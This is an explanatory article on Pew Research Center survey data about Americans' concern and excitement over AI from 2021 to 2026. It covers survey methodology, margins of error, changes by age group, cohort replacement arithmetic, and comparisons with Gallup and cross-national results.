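# Young Americans' growing concern about AI in Pew surveys, 2021 to 2026

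## What does Pew ask, and whom does it survey?

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American research organization that surveys the public about politics, religion, science and technology. Since November 2021 it has asked US adults six times how they feel about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do things people normally do, such as recognizing speech, identifying pictures or, more recently, holding a conversation. In the latest results, published on August 18, 2026, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 31% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and older, most of the rise in concern came in the first two years.

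These percentages come from one question with three possible answers, which Pew puts to several thousand people at a time.

### The question and its three answers

Pew asks how, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel." Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the order of the "excited" and "concerned" answers varies between respondents, so that a habit of picking the top option does not favor either side. The "equally" answer always comes last. Pew offers no "not sure" option, but people can skip the question, and about 1% do. "Concern" here means the share who choose "more concerned than excited", and "excitement" the share who choose the reverse.

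The answers show which of two feelings is stronger, but not how strong either one is. A person who is mildly uneasy about AI and sees little to like in it gives the same answer as a person who expects disaster. People with strong fears and equally strong hopes choose "equally", and so do people who feel very little either way, because no other option fits them better. The share answering "more concerned" can therefore rise without anyone worrying more. If a person's enthusiasm fades while their worry stays the same, their answer may move from "equally" to "more concerned". This may have happened among young adults, whose share answering "more excited" fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

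The question also doesn't specify what people are concerned about. In 2021 Pew asked those who chose "more concerned" to give their main reason in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2022), which lists the survey's questions and overall results, shows that the most common reason was the loss of human jobs (19%), followed by surveillance, hacking and digital privacy (16%) and a lack of human connection (12%). A fifth gave no reason. Pew has since asked about jobs in a separate question.

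Pew also asks separately how serious AI's risks are and how often people use it. In June 2025, when 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 57% rated its risks for society as high or very high, and 31% said they interacted with it at least several times a day (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel W173*, 2025). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 21% of those who were more concerned still used chatbots for health purposes, compared with 60% of those who were more excited.

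### Six surveys and one change of wording

Pew has asked the question on the following dates, with these results for all US adults:

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
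| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021, Pew defined "artificial intelligence computer programs" as programs designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech and pictures, and then asked about the increased use of such programs in daily life. From December 2022, it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead. It kept the definition, without the words "computer programs", but moved it to the preceding question, about how much people had heard or read about AI.

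If the new wording had a large effect, the results should have changed noticeably between 2021 and 2022. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) found little change in concern nationally, from 37% to 38%. Among adults under 30, it fell from 31% to 29%, according to the figures by age that McClain and Park published in 2026. This is weak evidence that the new wording had little effect. The surveys were thirteen months apart, so a real shift in opinion could have hidden an opposite effect of the wording, and respondents saw nearly the same definition both times. The preceding question also changed. In 2021, respondents had just said whether technology (or, for half the sample, science) had been mostly good or bad for society, and earlier questions can affect answers to later ones.

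A change in wording cannot explain the rise in national concern from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, because Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows the same question after the same definition. Pew still used both in June 2025. Its topline for June 2026 includes neither the definition nor the question about how much people had heard, so respondents may not have seen them that year. National concern changed by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026, so any omission is unlikely to have had a large effect on adults as a whole, but it could have affected one age group.

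People's answers may also depend on what they think "AI" means. In December 2022, Kennedy and colleagues tested whether people could recognize AI in ordinary products, and only 51% knew that email services use it to catch spam. A respondent who thought of robots in 2021 may think of chatbots in 2026. We can't tell from Pew's question whether people feel differently about the same technology or have a different technology in mind.

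### From a postal address to a survey answer

Pew surveys members of its American Trends Panel, roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take its surveys regularly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains that since 2018 Pew has recruited members from a random sample of home addresses on the US Postal Service's list. It writes to each household, asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey, and at the end invites that person to join the panel. Pew recruited earlier members through random telephone calls. Nobody can volunteer, because volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that matter. Pew puts an adult's chance of an invitation at about 1 in 26,000, and people in prison cannot be invited. It recruits every year to replace members who drop out and to add people who have just turned 18.

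Each survey of the panel, called a wave, has its own dates and sample. Pew invited 4,069 members to the June 2026 wave, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). It invited every non-Hispanic Asian member so that there would be enough of them to analyze separately, and chose the others at random in numbers that roughly matched each group's share of the population. Pew sent reminders over the week and paid members $5 to $20 for taking part. Of those invited, 3,488 completed the survey, a response rate of 86%.

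Of these, 3,362 answered online and 126 by telephone. From October 2016 to June 2024, Pew ran the panel's surveys entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to members without internet access at home. The tablets brought in fewer offline Americans than Pew had hoped, its panel manager explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. The AI surveys of 2021, 2022 and 2023 were therefore entirely online, while those from August 2024 onward came after Pew added the telephone option. Pew also switched its survey contractor in 2024. People sometimes give an interviewer different answers than they give online, but the change of method is unlikely to explain any large movement in the series, because telephone interviews made up less than 4% of the June 2026 total and national concern barely moved across the changeover, from 52% to 51%.

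The people who respond never match the population exactly, so Pew weights their answers. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 16% of respondents, each respondent in it counts 1.25 times. Pew first corrects for people's different chances of selection, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches population benchmarks for characteristics such as age, gender, education, race, region, religion and party. In Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023), the party benchmark applied to adults as a whole. By 2026, Pew also matched party within age groups, as well as the vote in the 2024 presidential election. This should give a more representative mix of young adults, but it means that Pew adjusted the 2023 and 2026 figures slightly differently.

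The panel keeps many of its members from year to year, but the people in each age group change as members get older. By June 2026, people from nearly five of the twelve birth years in the November 2021 under-30 group had passed 30, and people who were minors in 2021 had taken their place. Survey researchers use the term cohort replacement for change that comes from this turnover rather than from people changing their minds.

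Answering repeated surveys could change panelists, for instance by making them more interested in the subjects Pew asks about. Pew looked for this effect, called "panel conditioning", in 2021 and found no sign that it distorted estimates of news consumption, political discussion, party affiliation or voting, although members did become slightly more likely to register to vote. The study did not establish whether answering questions about AI changes panelists' views of it.

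### What a 3% response rate can distort

The 86% response rate covers only panel members who were invited to the June 2026 wave. Pew also calculates a cumulative response rate, which includes losses at every earlier step. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active when the wave began, and 86% of the members sampled responded. Multiplying these gives a cumulative rate of about 3%. The rate was the same in November 2021 (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology*) and was 4% in December 2022.

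A response rate this low causes nonresponse bias only if the people who answer differ systematically from those who do not on what the survey measures. In Pew Research Center's *The challenges of polling when fewer people are available to be polled*, Scott Keeter, then Pew's director of survey research, said that a low response rate makes this bias more possible but does not show that it exists.

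In *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, Keeter, Hatley and colleagues compared Pew's telephone polls, which had response rates of around 9%, with surveys in which most people take part. The two kinds of survey differed by about 1.5 points on average on party identification, but 46% of the telephone respondents said they had worked with neighbors, compared with 8% in the government's survey. People who answer polls also tend to be more active in their communities, and adjusting for age or education does not remove the difference. Pew now includes volunteering among its weighting benchmarks.

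These were telephone polls on other subjects, so the findings apply only partly to the AI question. Weighting can give the sample the right proportions of young people, graduates or Republicans, but it cannot ensure that the young people who answer feel the same about AI as those who never joined. Keeter thought that worries about privacy drive some refusals, and privacy was a leading reason for concern about AI in 2021, so the panel may somewhat understate concern. That is a guess, and there are no official figures on how people feel about AI to check it against.

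The trend is more reliable than any single figure because a bias of constant size would shift every wave equally and leave the change between waves unaffected. Bias could produce a false rise among adults under 30 only if it had changed within that age group since 2021. A steady cumulative response rate does not rule this out, but it gives no particular reason to suspect it.

### Margins of error by age

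Even with no bias at all, a random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error describes how far. At the usual 95% confidence level, if Pew drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure. For all 3,488 respondents in June 2026 the margin is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. For a subgroup it is wider, because fewer people stand behind the estimate. Kikuchi and colleagues give these figures for the same wave:

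| Age group | Respondents | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 569 | ±4.7 points |
| 30–49 | 1,256 | ±3.1 points |
| 50–64 | 902 | ±3.5 points |
| 65 and older | 756 | ±3.9 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many people. Weighting widens it because some answers count for more than others. A simple random sample of 569 people would have a margin of about 4.1 points, while Pew's weighted sample has a margin of 4.7. The result of 55% for adults under 30 is therefore compatible with a true figure from about 50% to 60%.

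The June 2026 survey is nearly as precise about young adults as the December 2022 survey, which had more than three times as many respondents. Only 930 of the 11,004 respondents in 2022 were under 30, and the margin of error for that group was 4.3 points. Young adults made up about 8% of respondents then and 16% in 2026, after Pew made a special effort to recruit them in 2024.

The change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey's own figure, because chance affects both. This margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For two waves with margins of 4.7 points each, it is about 6.6 points, so a smaller change in an age group's figure could be due to chance.

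## How did concern change in each age group?

In the summer of 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of people aged 50 to 64. By June 2026, that share had risen to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. These changes largely offset each other, so the national figure was 52% in both surveys.

McClain and Park published results by age for all six surveys. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

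| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and older |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

And these are the shares who were more excited than concerned:

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and older |
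| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 25% | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| December 2022 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| July–August 2023 | 17% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| August 2024 | 19% | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| June 2025 | 14% | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| June 2026 | 11% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

Everyone else felt both equally or did not answer.

### Young adults in 2021

Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that young adults' concern about AI had risen 24 points since 2021. Their excitement faded, but it was already a minority view in November 2021, when 43% felt equally concerned and excited, 31% were mainly concerned, and a smaller share were mainly excited, according to Pew Research Center (2022).

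Among young adults in 2021, concern led excitement by 6 points, which could be chance because the margin of error for that gap is about 7.5 points in a sample of that size. They are therefore better described as divided than as optimistic. People aged 30 to 49 were similar, with 34% concerned and 21% excited, while among people 65 and older, 43% were concerned and 11% were excited.

Concern among young adults rose by 24 points between 2021 and 2026, while excitement fell by 14, so at least 10 points of the rise had to come from a drop in the share who felt equally concerned and excited. That share fell from 43% in 2021 to about a third in 2026. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) put it at 39% in June 2025, so roughly half of the decline came after that. These are net changes, so the totals would look the same if some people had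 moved from excitement to mixed feelings while others moved from mixed feelings to concern.

The rise was also uneven. Concern was 31% in November 2021 and 29% in December 2022, then jumped to 42% within eight months. It was 39% in August 2024, then rose to 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026.

### Before and after the summer of 2023

Up to the summer of 2023, concern rose at every age. Since then the age groups have gone different ways:

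| Age group | Change in concern, 2021 to 2023 | Change in concern, 2023 to 2026 | Change in concern, 2021 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 points | +13 points | +24 points |
| 30–49 | +14 points | +3 points | +17 points |
| 50–64 | +18 points | −12 points | +6 points |
| 65 and older | +18 points | −2 points | +16 points |

Nearly all of the rise in concern between November 2021 and August 2023 came after December 2022. Up to then, concern had changed by no more than 2 points in any age group. By early August 2023, it had risen by 13 points from its December level among adults under 30, 14 among people aged 30 to 49, and 16 in each of the two older groups. An explanation for that jump has to account for a rise in all age groups at about the same time.

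McClain and Park found that concern among people aged 30 and older rose mainly in the first two years, which is right for that group as a whole. About a third of adults are aged 30 to 49, and the two older groups each make up a little under a quarter. Weighted by those shares, concern among everyone aged 30 and older was about 39% in 2021, 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2026.

Concern fell sharply among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 56%, 52% and then 47%, but the average for people over 30 obscures this. Among the others over 30, concern edged up from about 53% in 2023 to 54% in 2026. It has roughly leveled off both for people aged 30 to 49 and for those 65 and older, while the fall among people aged 50 to 64 has reversed two-thirds of that group's earlier rise.

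The share of them who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026. The share who felt both equally or did not answer grew from 34% to 45%, close to the 46% of 2021. Most of the net shift was from concern back to mixed feelings.

The same proportions show why the national figure barely changed between 2023 and 2026. The rise among adults under 30 added about 2.6 points to national concern, and the small rise among people aged 30 to 49 added another 1. The fall among people aged 50 to 64 subtracted about 2.8 points, and the slight dip among the oldest group subtracted another half a point, which nearly canceled the increases.

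By 2026, concern no longer rose steadily with age. In August 2024, each age group was more concerned than the one below it, and the oldest adults were 20 points above the youngest. By 2026 that gap was 4 points, and people aged 50 to 64 had gone from second most concerned to least. People 65 and older have had the highest figure in all six surveys, including 59% in 2026. Young adults have caught up with them, but the only group they have clearly overtaken is people aged 50 to 64.

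### Which changes are larger than chance?

Concern among adults under 30 rose 8 points, from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. The margin of error for this age group was 4.2 points in 2025 and 4.7 in 2026, so the margin for the change is √(4.2² + 4.7²), or about 6.3 points. Because the rise is larger than that, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pew publishes its percentages as whole numbers, so a reported 47% could be anything from 46.5% to 47.5%, and the difference between two reported figures can be off by as much as a point. Even if the unrounded difference between the two samples was only 7 points, it would still exceed 6.3 points.

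Pew has published margins by age for 2021, 2025 and 2026, and Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives them for August 2024. The same calculation for all four groups gives these results, in percentage points:

| Age group | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | 2024 to 2026 | 2021 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +8 ± 5.9 | +8 ± 6.3 | +16 ± 6.2 | +24 ± 6.9 |
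| 30–49 | +1 ± 3.7 | +3 ± 4.0 | +4 ± 4.0 | +17 ± 4.1 |
| 50–64 | −4 ± 4.4 | −5 ± 4.7 | −9 ± 4.7 | +6 ± 4.5 |
| 65 and older | −3 ± 4.2 | +3 ± 5.0 | 0 ± 4.9 | +16 ± 4.7 |

The clearest recent change is the 16-point rise in concern among young adults since 2024, which is more than twice its margin of error. It is better evidence of growing concern than either of the 8-point increases that make it up. Pew's table contains 20 changes from one survey to the next, and at 95% confidence about one in 20 would exceed its margin of error even if opinion never changed. A single annual change that barely exceeds its margin therefore deserves some caution.

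For people aged 50 to 64, the latest fall of 5 points is slightly larger than its margin of error of 4.7, but rounding could have turned a 4-point fall into a 5-point one, so it is unclear whether the fall exceeds the margin. The fall over two years is 9 points, which is well above its margin. The 12-point fall since 2023 is harder to test because Pew's methodology report for that survey gives no margins by age, but it is very likely above its margin too. It would be within the margin only if the 2023 margin for this group was above 11 points, and in 2021, when the survey had a similar number of respondents overall, the group's margin was 2.8.

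The drop in young adults' concern from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 could easily be chance, and their concern may have stayed flat or even risen slightly. The margin of error for the change is about 5.9 points, assuming that young adults' margin in 2023 was about the same as in December 2022, when Pew surveyed almost as many people.

Two changes can be nearly the same size even when only one exceeds its margin of error, so comparing age groups requires a margin for the difference between their changes. From 2024 to 2026, concern rose more among adults under 30 than in every older group. The difference was 12 points compared with people aged 30 to 49 (margin of 7.4), 25 points compared with those aged 50 to 64 (margin of 7.8), and 16 points compared with those 65 and older (margin of 7.9). The evidence for a difference between the youngest and oldest adults from 2021 to 2023 is weaker. Concern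 rose by 11 points among the youngest and 18 among the oldest, but the margin for that 7-point difference is probably about 8.

Young adults' excitement also fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, more than chance would explain. The most recent drop, from 14% to 11%, could on its own be due to chance.

The formula also applies to gaps between age groups within one survey. In June 2026, adults under 30 were 8 points more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, so that gap is probably real. They were 4 points more concerned than people aged 30 to 49 (margin 5.6) and 4 points less concerned than people 65 and older (margin 6.1), but both gaps are within the margin of error. McClain and Park also describe young adults' concern as on par with that of these two groups. Adults 65 and older were clearly more concerned than people aged 30 to 64.

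All the comparisons between surveys are approximate, because the formula assumes separate samples and many of Pew's panel members answer more than once. If the 2025 sample included unusually wary young people by chance, and many of them took part again in 2026, both figures would be too high and much of the error would cancel out in the difference. The true margin of error would then be smaller than the formula gives. For example, if the sampling errors in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.2, the margin on young adults' latest rise would shrink from 6.3 points to 5.6. The tests are therefore somewhat too strict, and the latest fall among people aged 50 to 64 might pass one that accounted for the overlap.

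The samples overlapped most in the surveys just before and after the 2023 jump, because Pew invited every active panel member to both. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023), only 571 of the 12,932 people invited in the summer of 2023 had joined that year. The other 96% had joined by the December 2022 survey, and close to nine in ten of those invited responded to each survey. The jump in national concern from 38% to 52% therefore came mostly from people who had answered the same question eight months earlier. The samples since 2024 overlap less, because Pew has invited only part of the panel each time.

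### Did people change their minds, or did the group change?

Cohort replacement could have raised young adults' measured concern about AI between 2024 and 2026 if the people who turned 18 in that time were far more concerned than those who turned 30.

People aged 18 to 29 come from twelve birth years. If each birth year contains the same number of people, two years of aging replaces two of the twelve, or a sixth of the group. The surveys were only 22 months apart, so a sixth slightly overstates the turnover this explanation relies on.

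Some of the people who were in the group throughout must have become more concerned. If concern among these people, who make up five-sixths of the group, had stayed at the 2024 figure of 39%, they would account for only 32.5 points of the 2026 total of 55%. The other 22.5 points would have to come from the newcomers. Since they are only a sixth of the group, 135% of them would have to be concerned, which is impossible.

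This calculation assumes that the people who left the group had been as concerned as those who stayed, which may be wrong. The assumption most favorable to cohort replacement is that none of the people who left was concerned in 2024. Then 46.8% of the stayers must have been concerned for the whole group to average 39%. If the stayers' views did not change, they would contribute 39 points in 2026, and 96% of the newcomers would have to be concerned to supply the remaining 16.

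The general rule is simpler than either example. If the stayers do not change, the change in the group's figure equals the share of the group replaced multiplied by the difference between newcomers and leavers:

change = share replaced × (newcomers' concern − leavers' concern)

If the people who stayed in the age group were equally concerned in both surveys, the whole 16-point rise would have to come from the sixth of the group that was replaced. Newcomers would have to be 96 points more concerned than the people who left. Even if the true rise was only 10 points, near the bottom of its margin of error, the difference would have to be 60 points. The widest gap between any two age groups in 2024, from the youngest adults to the oldest, was 20 points.

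If the difference between newcomers and stayers were more realistic, most of the rise would come from people who changed their minds. For example, if the share who were concerned in 2026 was 20 points higher among newcomers than among stayers, it would be about 52% among stayers. Assuming the stayers started at the group's average of 39%, their concern would have risen by 13 points.

Cohort replacement can explain even less of the jump from December 2022 to the summer of 2023. Only about a twentieth of the age group turns over in eight months, so to produce a 13-point rise, the share concerned would have to be more than 200 points higher among people entering the group than among those leaving it, and the gap can't exceed 100 points.

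The surveys of November 2021 and June 2026 were a little over four and a half years apart, long enough for newcomers to replace about 39% of the group. For replacement alone to produce the 24-point rise, the share concerned would have to be 62 points higher among newcomers than among leavers. If 31% of leavers had been concerned, the group's average in 2021, 93% of newcomers would have to be. If no leavers had been concerned, 62% of newcomers would be enough, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out replacement over this longer period.

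But that last case is hard to believe, because it requires that none of the leavers, who were in their mid-to-late twenties in 2021, was concerned when 34% of people aged 30 to 49 were. The shorter comparisons also show that many young adults changed their minds. Even if the share concerned in 2026 was 20 points higher among newcomers than among people who had been in the group since 2021, concern among those who stayed would still have risen from about 31% to 47%.

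The newcomers may have changed their minds as well. They were roughly 13 to 17 in November 2021, too young for Pew's panel, which includes only adults. High concern among them in 2026 could mean that they grew up wary of AI, or that they became wary at the same time as everyone else in their twenties.

Turnover also explains little of the fall among people aged 50 to 64. That group covers fifteen birth years, and about a fifth of it changed between 2023 and 2026. For turnover alone to produce a 12-point fall, the people who turned 50 would have to be about 60 points less concerned than the people who turned 65. Judging by the neighboring age groups, the difference is more like 10 points. Turnover would then account for about 2 of the 12 points, and the rest would come from people who stayed in the group and became less concerned.

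### What interviewing the same people twice could add

The arithmetic assumes that each survey represented the population equally well. But Pew's panel changes as some members leave and others join. If new recruits in their twenties were warier of AI than existing members of the same age, young adults' concern would appear to rise even if no one's views had changed.

Pew tried to recruit more young adults in 2024, which could have contributed to the measured rise in their concern, but the timing doesn't fit well. Adults under 30 made up 9% of respondents in 2021 and 14% in August 2024, when their concern was 39%. Their share was 15% in 2025 and 16% in 2026. Most of the shift in the age mix therefore came before the latest rise in concern, though turnover among the young respondents could still have changed the group's views.

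A researcher could see how individual people's views changed by taking everyone who answered in both 2024 and 2026, grouping them by their first answer, and counting how many gave each answer the second time. Young adults' 16-point rise could mean that 16% of them became concerned and nobody stopped being concerned, or that 30% became concerned and 14% stopped. The second pattern would mean that many young adults don't have a settled view of AI. The comparison would also show whether excited people went straight to concern or had mixed feelings first.

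Pew has analyzed repeat respondents before. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024) gives sample sizes and margins of error for people who answered both Wave 146 and Wave 151 of the panel. Anyone who registers for an account can get individual answers to the November 2021 AI survey from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99*. Outside researchers could analyze repeat respondents' answers to the AI question if the later surveys' data are available and allow them to match each person's answers.

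Small samples would limit any comparison of the same young adults' answers over time. Pew surveyed 763 adults under 30 in August 2024 and 569 in June 2026, and only some of them took part both times. If 200 did, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 8 points, although the margin for the change in their answers could be smaller. People who stay on a panel for years may also differ from those who leave.

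The longer comparison, from 2021 to 2026, would also help show why concern rose among young adults. People who were 18 to 29 in 2021 were about 22 to 34 by June 2026, so some of them now count toward the 30-to-49 group, where concern has risen by only 3 points since 2023. If those who have passed 30 became as concerned as those still under 30, the rise would be specific to their generation, and it would show up more in the older group's figures as more of them turn 30. If their concern rose much less, the cause would more likely be something about being in one's twenties now.

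## Do other questions, surveys and countries show the same shift?

The rise in young adults' concern comes from a single Pew question, but young Americans' answers to other questions and other pollsters have mostly moved the same way. It is less clear that young people are now the most worried age group, and in most other countries they were less concerned than older adults as recently as 2025.

### Harm to society and harm to oneself

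In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults what impact they thought AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years. They could answer positive, negative, equally positive and negative, or not sure. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on society, compared with 35% to 39% in the older groups. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect a negative impact on themselves, at 37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups.

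People 65 and older were more likely than young adults to answer "not sure", both about society (21% compared with 8%) and about their own lives (29% compared with 12%). These answers don't count toward the negative share, so part of the age gap may come from older people's uncertainty rather than greater optimism. To remove this effect, we can divide each group's negative share by the share who did not answer "not sure". For young adults' views on society, that is 48 ÷ 92, or 52%.

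| Age group | Negative for society, everyone | Negative for society, without "not sure" | Negative for them personally, everyone | Negative for them personally, without "not sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 48% | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 44% | 30% | 36% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 43% | 28% | 35% |
| 65 and older | 35% | 44% | 28% | 39% |

The gap is smaller, but young adults are still 8 or 9 points more negative than older groups about AI's effect on society. The margin of error for such a difference would be 5 or 6 points if the February sample had about the same mix of ages as the June sample. When people are asked about AI's effect on them personally, the gap between young adults and those 65 and older shrinks from 9 points to 3, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

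People 65 and older also resemble young adults in how few of them expect to benefit from AI. Excluding "not sure" answers, 24% of the oldest group and 23% of the youngest thought AI would be good for them personally, compared with about 30% of people between 30 and 64. In June 2026, concern on the trend question was also highest among the oldest and youngest adults.

Which of those groups appears more worried depends on the question. In June, people 65 and older had the highest concern, at 59%, but in February they were the least likely to expect AI to harm society. One possible reason is that the trend question has no "not sure" option. Older people who can't tell where AI is heading may find that worrying and answer "more concerned", but answer "not sure" when asked about the next 20 years. If so, young adults are no more uneasy than the oldest Americans, but they are more certain that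 things will go badly.

Young adults differ from older adults on only some questions. In the February survey, 61% to 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

These February figures cover only one point in time, so they cannot show whether young adults' expectations have worsened. But Pew asked in both 2024 and 2026 whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the US. The share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Young adults went from slightly below the national figure to slightly above it, much as they did on the trend question.

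### Excitement, anger and anxiety among people aged 14 to 29

All of those figures come from Pew's own panel, so anything unusual about the young people on it would affect every figure. The polling company Gallup used its own panel to ask young people about AI in 2025 and 2026, in partnership with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education programs, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm.

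According to Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, 2026. That is roughly Generation Z (Gen Z), born between 1997 and 2012. Like Pew, Gallup recruits its panel at random, mostly from postal addresses, and does not accept volunteers. The respondents were 877 panel members aged 18 to 29 and 695 people aged 14 to 18 whom Gallup reached through parents on the panel. The margin of error for the full sample is 3.6 points.

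Gallup asked about several emotions separately. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) gives the figures for both years for three of them, and the share who felt anxious stayed at slightly more than 40%:

| AI makes them feel | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 points |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 points |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 points |
| Anxious | about 40% | about 40% | little change |

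If the 2025 survey was about as precise as the 2026 one, the margin of error for a change between them is about 5 points. Excitement, hope and anger all changed by well over that amount. In an interview in *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher who worked on the report, said that anxiety was the most common feeling in 2025, followed by excitement and hopefulness, so nerves and enthusiasm roughly balanced. By 2026 the most common feelings were anxiety and anger.

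The finding that young people were no more anxious than a year earlier seems to differ from Pew's trend, in which young adults' concern rose by 8 points between June 2025 and June 2026.

Gallup's respondents can report several feelings at once, so the shares do not have to add up to 100% and one can change without the others changing. Pew's respondents have to choose a single answer, so someone can move from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned than excited" just by becoming less excited.

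Gallup's totals are consistent with many people having made that move. When 40% of young people were anxious and 36% were excited, at least 4% must have been anxious but not excited. When only 22% were excited, that minimum rose to 18%. The true shares may have been well above these minimums in both years, so the totals don't prove that the group grew.

Excitement also fell much more in Gallup's survey than in Pew's, where the share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell by only 3 points in the latest year. People who had been equally excited and worried were already in Pew's middle category, so when their excitement faded, they would have left that category rather than the excited one. This fits the drop in the share of young adults with mixed feelings over the same year.

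Anger rose as enthusiasm faded. Pew doesn't offer anger as an answer, and an angry person would probably choose "more concerned". Gallup also asked young workers to weigh AI's risks in the workforce against its benefits, which is closer to what Pew asks. The share who thought the risks were greater rose by 11 points in a year, to 48%. The question covers only work and only people who have jobs, but the increase was about as large as the change in Pew's measure, and it happened while anxiety stayed flat.

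Gallup's survey is therefore good evidence, independent of Pew's panel and wording, that young Americans' feelings about AI worsened in 2025 and early 2026. It is weaker evidence about young adults in particular, because about 44% of the respondents were 18 or younger. Teenagers are unlikely to be behind the rise in anger, though, since Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest. Gallup also did not survey anyone over 29 for this series, so older Americans could have lost their excitement just as quickly. The only evidence that they did not is Pew's finding that concern among people 30 and older barely changed over that year.

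### Age gaps in 25 countries

In 2025 Pew put its trend question to people in 25 countries, including the US. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, combined surveys of 28,333 people in 24 countries, carried out between January and April, with the American survey from June. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the others. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 50% in the US and Italy to 16% in South Korea, with a median of 34%. Some of the results were:

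| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Did not answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

The last column is 100% minus the other three, so rounding may put it off by a point or so. That column matters most in India, where about a quarter of people gave no answer and only 14% had heard a lot about AI. Low concern there partly reflects people who had no opinion.

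In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be more concerned than excited about AI. The largest gap that *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes was in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and older were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34. In Israel, 46% of people under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those 50 and older. Older people in many of these countries were less likely to answer the question, so counting only people who gave an opinion would raise the share of older people who were concerned and widen the gap.

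The count of 18 may also be too low. Pew surveyed about 1,200 people in the average country outside the US, perhaps 300 of them under 35. With samples of that size, Pew could miss a gap of less than about 7 or 8 points.

The US was one of the 18, but its gap was relatively small. Pew's American figures use different age bands, so comparing them with the other countries requires estimation. If Americans aged 30 to 34 answered like the whole 30-to-49 group, about 47% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited in June 2025, compared with about 54% of those 50 and older. The same calculation gives a gap of about 16 points in August 2024 and almost none in June 2026.

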